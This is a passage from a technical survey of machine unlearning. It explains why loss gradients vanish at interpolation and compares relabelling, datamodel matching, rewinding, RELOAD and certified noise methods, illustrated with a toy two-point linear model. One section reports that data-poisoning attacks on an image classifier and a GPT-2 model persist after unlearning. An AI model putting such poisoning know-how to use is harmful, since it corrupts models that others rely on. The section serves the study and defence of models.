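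The extra parameters that let a model fit every label, and so make the loss gradient vanish, also help with these goals because they let the model change one prediction at a time. In the one-parameter model with labels 1 and 3, lowering the prediction for the 3 also lowers the prediction for the 1, because the model makes the same prediction for both. In the two-point model, the second coordinate can change the prediction for x₂ without affecting x₁. Alon and Dar found a similar effect in their networks, where unlearning changed the classifications in small regions around the forgotten examples and left most others unchanged.

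The methods could also change the model despite a small gradient on the original labels. Alon and Dar used cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches zero, and tuned each method on validation data, so they could reject settings that barely changed the model. Using random labels avoids the small gradient altogether, because a model that fits the old label has a large loss on the new one.

Of the five methods, only L1-sparsity failed to remove bias from overparameterised networks. It is also the only one that does not use the forget set. Its penalty was evidently not enough to make the network misclassify the forgotten examples.

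### Poisons that survive unlearning

A model can pass a membership test and still retain traces of the forgotten data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a more sensitive test by adding faint random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and recording it. They then checked whether the model's loss was unusually sensitive to changes in the direction of each example's noise. For a model that had not been trained on the noise, the average alignment between the gradient and the noise would be zero. The measure divides by the length of the gradient, so it can detect a trace even when the gradient is small.

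"Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks" tested eight unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews. Each method received all the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. On the image classifier, most methods looked successful under a standard membership test. However, a test for traces of the noise added to the poisoned examples showed that none had fully removed the poison.

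Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried attacks that do visible damage, including one that lowers accuracy on all test images. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning, when 750 or 1,250 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent on the retain set | 87.71% | 86.69% |
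| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to guessing among ten classes, while plain descent on the retain set repaired most of the damage. Descent probably did so well because of how the attack works. The attacker picks bad parameter values, then alters the poisoned images until their loss gradients cancel those of the clean images at those values. Deleting the poison leaves the clean images' gradients uncancelled, which gives descent a large gradient to follow. The gradients from the labels 1 and 3 in the one-parameter model cancel in the same way.

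No method worked against every attack. Gradient descent generally failed against the noise and against targeted attacks, which make a model misclassify particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of both on the image classifier but not on GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning can fail even when gradients don't vanish. The first is that the retrained model may be too far from the original for a method limited to a few steps to reach. In logistic regression on ResNet-18 features, deleting poisoned examples changed the retrained model much more than deleting clean examples of the same kind.

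The second is the direction of the update from clean data, which in a linear regression was nearly perpendicular to the change needed to remove the poison. Training on clean data then can't remove the poison's effect, however large the gradients are, just as training on x₁ never changes the second coordinate of the two-point model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that complete unlearning has to use gradients from the poisoned examples. This is true of methods that only add up loss gradients, but the projection behind MinNorm-OG is exact for linear models without using the forgotten examples.

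### Why some models resist unlearning

Models also differ in how easily repeated steps dislodge them from a minimum. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study this by assuming that every example's loss gradient is exactly zero at the trained parameters θ*. Close to θ*, the gradient of example i is then approximately

Hᵢ(θ − θ*),

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of that example's loss. All movement comes from curvature acting on a small initial displacement. Chang and Khanna therefore start from a small random displacement and ask whether it shrinks or grows.

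Chang and Khanna's update combines descent on random batches of the retain set with ascent on random batches of the forget set. The outcome depends on *coherence*, which measures how much different examples curve the loss in the same directions. For a linear model with squared loss, the basic version of coherence is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute inner products |xᵢ·xⱼ|, divided by the largest squared length of an input. It equals 1 for perpendicular inputs of equal length and n for n identical inputs. For unlearning, they calculate it over pairs of one retained and one forgotten example.

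Ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set largely cancel when coherence is high, because they act along the same directions, so the model stays near θ*. When coherence is low, the random choice of batches can push the model away from θ*. Chang and Khanna prove that the model's distance from θ* grows without limit if the curvature exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises with coherence and falls with the learning rate.

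Simulations to check the threshold used 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples, a largest curvature of 2 and a weight of 0.1 on ascent. At a learning rate of 1, the formula guarantees escape for coherence up to about 212 with batches of 5 examples, but only up to about 71 with batches of 25. If every step uses all the examples, the random variation disappears and the theorem no longer guarantees escape. The simulated boundary between staying and escaping was close to the predicted one.

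Gradient ascent can also leave a minimum without noise from random batches. In the two-point model, the displacement grows under ascent because x₂ curves the loss in a direction where x₁ has no curvature to oppose it. An overparameterised model gives most examples some direction of their own, so this mechanism may matter more in practice than the one the theorem describes.

### Memorised examples are easier to dislodge

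The theory implies, oddly, that memorisation makes forgetting easier. Coherence is low when a model fits an example through its random details, because those details are nearly perpendicular to those of other examples, and high when the examples share a strong common pattern. Chang and Khanna support this with bounds on coherence for a small convolutional network trained on a mixture of signal and noise.

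They also tested it on a ResNet-18 that classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. They added noise to the images to make the network memorise more, then unlearned 10% of the training set (the forget set). The table shows the average loss on the forget set for three levels of noise.

| Unlearning steps | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 |
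| 100 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| 200 | 0.072 | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| 300 | 0.389 | 0.563 | 1.487 |
| 400 | 1.436 | 2.390 | 5.515 |
| 450 | 2.503 | 2.932 | 5.581 |

Repeated ascent from a tiny loss should produce this slow start and later rise. The network with the most noise moved fastest. The difference between the other two is less certain because results varied widely between runs. At 450 steps, the standard deviation for the lowest noise level was 2.3, almost as large as the average.

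A model can leave the original minimum, which Chang and Khanna treat as success, and still end up far from the retrained model. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. By step 450, all three networks had a higher average loss than that on the forgotten images, so they did worse than guessing. A retrained network would normally recognise many of those images.

### Knowing when to stop

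Gradient ascent changes a model too little at first and too much later, so a developer has to know when to stop. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested this by comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. They used ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tried many settings of gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retain set. Most runs either left the model close to the original or broke it.

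The results depended heavily on which images were deleted. For ten random images, some runs of plain gradient ascent came close to matching retraining, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point. For a set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For another set, some runs that mixed ascent and descent brought the model closer to a retrained one without breaking it. Those runs used about 25% as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

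Picking the best run afterwards is not a solution, because it requires comparing the runs with retrained models. The loss on the forget set is a poor substitute for that comparison, because the correct loss is unknown and differs between examples.

For a forget set chosen at random, at least the average is predictable. A retrained model has never seen these images, so it should do about as well on them as on test images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the probability of the two accuracies differing by ε or more is at most

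2 exp(−2|F|ε²),

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 of them, a gap of five percentage points has a probability of at most 1.3%. Ascent that drives accuracy on such a set far below test accuracy has therefore moved past the retrained model.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. The two sets share patterns, so gradient ascent on the forget set also damages what the model learned from the retain set. This would be a problem even if the gradients were large. They exempt influence functions from this criticism because these estimate the retrained parameters instead of trying to make the model worse on the forget set.

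## Where else can the missing information come from?

Several unlearning methods avoid the vanishing gradient by using something other than the loss at the end of training. Some give the forgotten examples new labels, some predict what the retrained model would output, and some return to an earlier point in training. Others add noise to hide any remaining trace of the forgotten examples. Depending on the method, the developer needs the retained data, records saved during training, or thousands of extra models, or has to accept a less accurate model.

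### New labels for the forgotten examples

A perfectly fitted example has a loss gradient of zero because its residual is zero, so changing its label makes the gradient nonzero. In the two-point example, the original model (1, 2, 0) predicts 3 for x₂, while the retrained model predicts 1. If the developer relabels x₂ as 1, its residual becomes 1 − 3 = −2. Gradient descent on both examples then ends at the vector closest to (1, 2, 0) that fits the labels 1 and 1. Fitting x₁ requires a = 1, fitting x₂ requires a + b = 1, and c stays at 0, which gives the retrained model, (1, 0, 0).

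The label has to be the right one. A label of 7 would also restore the gradient, but refitting would end at (1, 6, 0), which is further from the retrained model than the original model was.

Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *MUSO*, derive the right label for any overparameterised linear model trained with squared loss, provided that training ends at the interpolator closest to its starting point. Let θ₀ be the parameters at the start of the original training, and let Π project a vector onto the span of the retained inputs. The new label for a forgotten input x is

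ỹ = x · [θ₀ + Π(θ* − θ₀)].

The formula uses only the initial parameters, the trained parameters and the inputs. In the two-point example with training from zero, the bracket is (1, 0, 0) and the label for x₂ is 1. If training had started at (0, 5, 0), the bracket would be (1, 5, 0) and the label would be 6. Retraining from that start also gives (1, 5, 0), so the label is again correct.

The bracketed expression is the retrained model, because it is the same projection that Block and colleagues use for linear models, measured from the starting point θ₀. A developer who can calculate the labels for a linear model could therefore use this expression directly and skip the relabelling. The theorem proves that relabelling can be exact, but for linear models it doesn't reduce the computation that unlearning requires.

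Yang and colleagues checked the formula on an overparameterised linear classifier of MNIST digits. The table shows the average squared difference per parameter from the retrained model.

| Method | Deleting a whole class | Deleting part of a class |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.1027 | 0.0554 |
| Random wrong labels | 0.1037 | 0.0566 |
| Labels from an untrained network | 0.1039 | 0.0577 |
| MUSO | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

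Both of the other relabelling methods moved the model slightly further from the retrained one. Accuracy on the forgotten images did not show this. After part of a class was deleted, the model given labels from an untrained network classified 87.60% of the forgotten images correctly, the same as the retrained model. But its accuracy on test images was only 83.25%, compared with 92.10% for the retrained model.

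For neural networks, Yang and colleagues treat the last layer as a linear model whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. Those features change during training, so the algorithm alternates between calculating new labels and briefly training on them. It estimates the projection from a sample of the retained data. Yang and colleagues consider this practical for hundreds of features and tens of thousands of examples, but difficult for millions of examples.

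The labels are no longer exact, because the formula assumes fixed features and fine-tuning changes them. Yang and colleagues argue that the change is small enough to keep the approximation reasonable. But if the features barely change, the earlier layers also keep much of what they learned from the forget set.

### Predicting what the retrained model would output

A developer could also estimate the retrained model's outputs directly and train the original model to match them. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a solution to what it calls the "missing targets" problem, in which a developer using gradient ascent doesn't know what loss to aim for on each forgotten example. When the paper tested SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the model's predictions on many forgotten images came close to the retrained model's and then overshot them, while its predictions on others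 were still approaching their targets. For some examples, the developer doesn't even know whether to raise or lower the loss, since retraining without the forgotten images can also raise the loss on retained images that resemble them.

They first tested an idealised version, *oracle matching*, in which the developer already knows the retrained model's outputs. It minimises

Σ (f(θ, x) − f(θ_R, x))²,

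where θ_R is the retrained model and the sum covers the forget set and a sample of the retain set. A forgotten example now has a nonzero gradient whenever the two models disagree on it, and the gradient disappears once they agree, so the method has a natural stopping point.

Georgiev and colleagues compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models on CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Oracle matching came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training from scratch needed more than 60% of a full training run to match oracle matching on the forget set. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to preserve predictions on most of the retain set.

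This suggests that, for the forget sets tested, a model with parameters close to the original ones can make nearly the same predictions as the retrained model. It does not show that this model has the same parameters as the retrained one, or that its parameters contain no trace of the forgotten data.

#### Estimating the outputs

To replace the unavailable oracle, Georgiev and colleagues use *datamodels*, which predict a model's output from a list of the examples it trained on. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that assigns each training example i a coefficient βᵢ(x) for its effect on the output for x. The estimated output after deleting the forget set is

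f(θ*, x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the forget set.

Fine-tuning the original model to match these estimates is *datamodel matching*.

Datamodels avoid the vanishing gradient because they compare models trained with an example to models trained without it. The regression therefore captures the change in output from removing the example, which an influence function misses.

The coefficients are still approximate, because they assume that the effects of different examples add up. In the two-point example, training from zero on each possible subset gives these predictions for x₂:

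- 0 after training on nothing
- 1 after training on x₁
- 3 after training on x₂
- 3 after training on both.

Adding x₂ raises the prediction by 3 without x₁ and by 2 with it, so an ordinary regression on these four cases gives x₂ a coefficient of 2.5. Subtracting this from the original prediction of 3 gives an estimate of 0.5 after x₂ is deleted, but the correct value is 1. An influence function would leave the prediction at 3.

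In the image experiments, datamodel matching worked nearly as well as matching the true outputs, and better than all the earlier gradient-based methods that Georgiev and colleagues tried. Those earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Using only each example's effect on its own prediction worked for random forget sets, but it left large errors when the forgotten images were related, because it ignored effects between examples.

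#### The cost of the estimates

The reported computation excludes building the datamodels, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. They treat this as one-time computation that a developer can spread over many requests. For a single request, retraining once would take far less computation. They tested only one deletion at a time and warn that the datamodels might need recalibrating after many updates.

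TRAK, another attribution method, used about a thousandth of the computation. Unlearning with TRAK was less accurate but still better than with the earlier methods. TRAK approximates an influence function, so its estimates should also shrink as the models get closer to fitting their training data perfectly. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

The method is also hard to scale to tasks with many classes, because it has to predict a separate output for each. Georgiev and colleagues say that language modelling and the full ImageNet dataset would need additional techniques.

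#### Why the forget set helps

Georgiev and colleagues also studied ridge regression with 400 parameters, 100 examples and 5 deletions. Less than 0.01% of the change needed to reach the retrained model lay in the span of the retained inputs. Matching the retrained model's outputs on the retain set alone therefore made negligible progress, even with exact outputs to match. Matching outputs on both the retain and forget sets converged quickly.

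Ordinary gradient descent on the retain set also reached the retrained model, because the ridge penalty pulled the parameters in the remaining directions. With a penalty of λ = 4, gradient descent was much slower than oracle matching, and with λ = 400 it was slightly faster.

### Differentiating the whole training run

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict a retrained model's outputs without training thousands of models on different subsets. The method treats the entire training run as a function of the examples' weights, calculates first- and higher-order derivatives, and uses a Taylor series to estimate the output when some weights are set to zero. The calculation follows every update, including the early ones, when the residuals were still large.

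Storing all the derivatives would be impossible, because the number of second derivatives alone is the square of the number of examples. Gunn instead repeats the training run with the weights shifted in random directions, using arithmetic that tracks several orders of derivative at once. The saved results are enough to estimate the effect of any small deletion. To predict outputs within an error of ε, the method needs roughly 1/ε² times the computation and storage of ordinary training, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 100 times as much for an error of 0.1 and about 10,000 times as much for 0.01.

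The guarantee relies on an assumption called *stability*, which requires the terms of the Taylor series to shrink very quickly as their order rises. Repeated training on the same example can break it. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0 and takes 200 gradient steps of size 0.1 on a single example with label 2 and weight w. It ends at

2[1 − (1 − 0.1w)²⁰⁰].

This is almost exactly 2 at w = 1 and 0 at w = 0. The first ten derivatives at w = 1 account for less than 1% of the change, and the first twenty for just over half. The number of derivatives needed rises in proportion to the length of training.

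The problem can disappear if training uses each example only once. For a linear model with squared loss, the final parameters are then an exactly linear function of any one example's weight, so the first derivative correctly predicts the effect of deleting that example. Stability is therefore more plausible for a model trained in one pass than for one trained until it fits its data perfectly. Gunn found that stability held in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

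The method predicts outputs but does not produce new parameters. A developer could fine-tune a model to match these predictions, as in datamodel matching. However, Gunn cautions that predicting the effect of deletion does not by itself solve unlearning and can harm privacy.

### Returning to an earlier point in training

A simpler way to use the training history is to take the loss gradient at the initial parameters θ₀, before the model has fitted anything. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi et al., 2022) does this. If training used an example z for m steps of size η, and the parameters moved little, the updates from z would add up to about −ηm∇ℓ(θ₀; z). The method cancels this sum by adding ηm∇ℓ(θ₀; z) to the trained parameters. (With batches, the formula also divides by the batch size.) The developer needs only the initial parameters, the forgotten example and a few training settings.

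The approximation fails when training continues until the model fits its data. In the two-point example, 100 steps of size 0.1 from zero give about (1.01, 1.98, 0). The residual of x₂ falls from 3 to almost zero, so its updates add up to about 1.98 × x₂. The formula uses a residual of 3 at every step, so it subtracts 0.1 × 100 × 3 = 30 copies of x₂, which gives about (−29, −28, 0).

The final gradient underestimates the example's effect because the residual has vanished, and the initial gradient overestimates it because the residual has not yet started to shrink. A record of every update from x₂ would give the right total, but subtracting that total would still give the wrong result, because the updates from x₁ also depended on x₂. Thudi and colleagues found that the error grows with the number of training steps and proposed adding a term to the training loss to limit it.

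*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) instead resumes training from parameters saved earlier, using only the retain set, and then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining difference from a retrained model. The retained examples' gradients can then change in response to the deletion, at least for the later part of training. Mu and Klabjan prove an (ε, δ)-unlearning guarantee for non-convex losses.

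How much rewinding to a checkpoint removes depends on when the model learned the example to be forgotten. Suppose the two-point model trains for 200 steps of size 0.1. Descent on x₁ never changes the second coordinate, so continuing from a checkpoint on x₁ alone leaves that coordinate at its checkpoint value.

| Checkpoint | Steps undone | Second coordinate afterwards, before noise |
|---|---|---|
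| Step 100 | 100 | 1.98 |
| Step 50 | 150 | 1.86 |
| Step 10 | 190 | 1.27 |
| Step 1 | 199 | 0.30 |
| Step 0 | 200 | 0 |

Undoing half of the training removes about 1% of what the model learned from x₂ in this coordinate, and the noise would have to hide the rest. Removing all of it requires undoing all of the training, which amounts to retraining.

### A gradient stored at the end of training

RELOAD, the method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also uses information saved from training, but it saves the gradient at the end. Its purpose is to let a company delete the forget set immediately instead of keeping it until unlearning is finished. The company stores the loss gradient of the full training set. When it needs the forget-set gradient, it subtracts the retain-set gradient from the stored one:

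∇L(θ*; F) = ∇L(θ*; D) − ∇L(θ*; R).

RELOAD then takes three steps.

1. It makes a single gradient ascent step with the recovered forget-set gradient.
2. It gives each parameter a "knowledge value", which is the absolute value of its forget-set gradient divided by that of its full-data gradient, with a small constant added to both. It resets the parameters with the lowest values to fresh starting values.
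3. It trains on the retain set until convergence.

A low value marks a parameter for resetting because a small gradient on the forget set is taken as a sign that the parameter already fits the forgotten data well.

The paper addresses the objection that the stored gradient approaches zero at the end of training by arguing that a total gradient of zero does not imply zero gradients for subsets of the data. That is correct when the gradients of different examples cancel, but at exact interpolation every example's gradient is zero. The ascent step then has no effect, and every knowledge value equals the small constant divided by itself, which is 1. The rule resets every parameter at or below a chosen quantile, so these ties would make it reset the whole model, and the third step would be retraining from scratch. If the software broke the ties, it would reset an arbitrary selection of parameters.

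The knowledge values can still be informative close to interpolation because they are ratios. After the two-point model has trained for 100 steps, its forget-set gradient is about (−0.008, −0.008, 0) and its full-data gradient is about (0.005, −0.008, 0). If the added constant is much smaller than these numbers, the knowledge values are about 1.6, 1 and 1. Resetting the two coordinates with the lowest values to zero and training on x₁ gives (1, 0, 0), the retrained model. The example is favourable because a single coordinate happens to hold everything that only x₂ determines. If the constant is much larger than the gradients, all three values are close to 1 and no longer distinguish the coordinates.

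RELOAD did well against other approximate methods. After it deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the forget set was within 0.30 percentage points of the retrained model's, while the gap for gradient ascent was 18.77 points. Its success probably depends heavily on resetting and retraining. When RELOAD removed the digit 8 from a house-number classifier, the model still classified an example image as an 8 after the ascent step, and the prediction changed only after the reset. In the paper's ablations, however, every step was necessary.

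### Hiding the difference with noise

Doikov and Koloskova (2026) point out in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* that adding enough Gaussian noise turns any training algorithm into an unlearning method, but the noise may also erase useful information about the retain set.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use this noise-only approach as a baseline. It shrinks the parameter vector to a maximum length C₀ if it is longer, then adds noise to each parameter with variance

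8C₀² ln(1.25/δ) / ε².

The original two-point model has parameters 1, 2 and 0, so its length is √5. With C₀ = √5, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 22, much larger than any parameter. The noisy model reveals little about x₂, but it is also useless for predicting x₁.

#### Spreading the noise over further training

Koloskova and colleagues instead propose training on the retain set, limiting the length of each gradient to C₁ and adding noise at every step. Their proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. Both runs use only the retain set. The gradient limit stops any step from pushing them far apart, and the noise makes them progressively harder to distinguish.

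The proof makes no assumptions about the loss. Earlier guarantees for non-convex models, including the one for Rewind-to-Delete, require a smooth loss, which excludes standard ReLU networks. The method also does not rely on a forget-set gradient, so the guarantee still holds when the model interpolates its training data.

For T steps of size γ without a ridge penalty, the variance of the noise at each step is

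σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

If the developer makes γ smaller as T increases, so that C₁γT = C₀, the noise per step shrinks towards zero, but the total noise may not. In a direction where the retain set has no curvature, nothing corrects the noise, so it accumulates to a variance of σ²T = 36 log(1/δ)C₀²/ε². For the two-point model, with the same settings as before, the standard deviation is about 46 regardless of the number of steps. Further training on x₁ without noise could restore the model's prediction for x₁ without weakening the guarantee, but it would leave this noise in the flat directions.

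A ridge penalty counteracts the accumulation by shrinking the parameters at every step. The theorem for this case requires each step to shrink them by more than half before adding the gradient and noise. Ten such steps would reduce a second coordinate of 2 to below 0.002. They would shrink everything the model learned from the retain set just as fast, so the process starts to resemble retraining.

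These calculations use the simple published bounds. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice and report that their method outperforms existing baselines on deep networks.

#### Less noise for easier deletions

Later work tries to reduce the damage to accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds noise to one block of parameters at a time. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), Benarroch, Atif and Cappé adapt the noise to the example being deleted. They argue that most deletion requests need less noise than the worst case, because examples differ greatly in their influence.

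In the two-point model, deleting x₂ moves the retrained parameters by 2, while deleting x₁ moves them by about 0.7. Enough noise to hide the deletion of x₂ would be more than the deletion of x₁ needs. But to adjust the noise for each point, a developer would need a reliable way to measure these distances, and ordinary influence functions would estimate both as zero.

#### Moving closer before adding noise

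The noise can be much smaller if the update first brings the model close to the retrained one. Doikov and Koloskova do this by taking repeated Newton steps on the retain set, for linear models with losses such as squared error or logistic loss. Their method requires a penalty that curves upwards in every direction, such as a ridge penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² added to the average loss.

They also bound how far the model has to move. With a ridge penalty, the distance between the original and retrained parameters is at most

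(m/n) × (length of the forget-set gradient at the retrained model) / μ,

where m of the n examples are deleted and the gradient includes the penalty. This gradient generally remains nonzero even if the original model interpolates, because the retrained model has not fitted the forgotten examples. If the retrained model predicts them well, the gradient is small and so is the distance.

The bound can be very loose when the penalty is small. For the two-point model with μ = 0.005, it gives a maximum distance of about 283, while the actual distance is about 2. As μ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

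The noise required depends on the distance left after the Newton steps, so this looseness does not directly increase it. If the steps bring the model within 0.001 of the retrained one, a guarantee with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Further steps reduce the distance quickly. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, whereas for gradient descent it also grows in proportion to 1/μ.

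In their main version, Doikov and Koloskova use the inverse of the matrix Σ xxᵀ over the retain set to add less noise in directions where the retained inputs vary a lot and more where they vary little. In an overparameterised model, that matrix has no inverse because some directions contain no retained data. The privacy proof allows other matrices, such as the identity, so a developer could still add equal noise in every direction, but the fast convergence result uses the data matrix. The paper includes no experiments.

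These Newton steps amount to retraining from a different starting point. For squared loss, one step is enough wherever you start, so this saves computation only when the loss takes several steps and the starting point is close enough to the answer to reduce that number.
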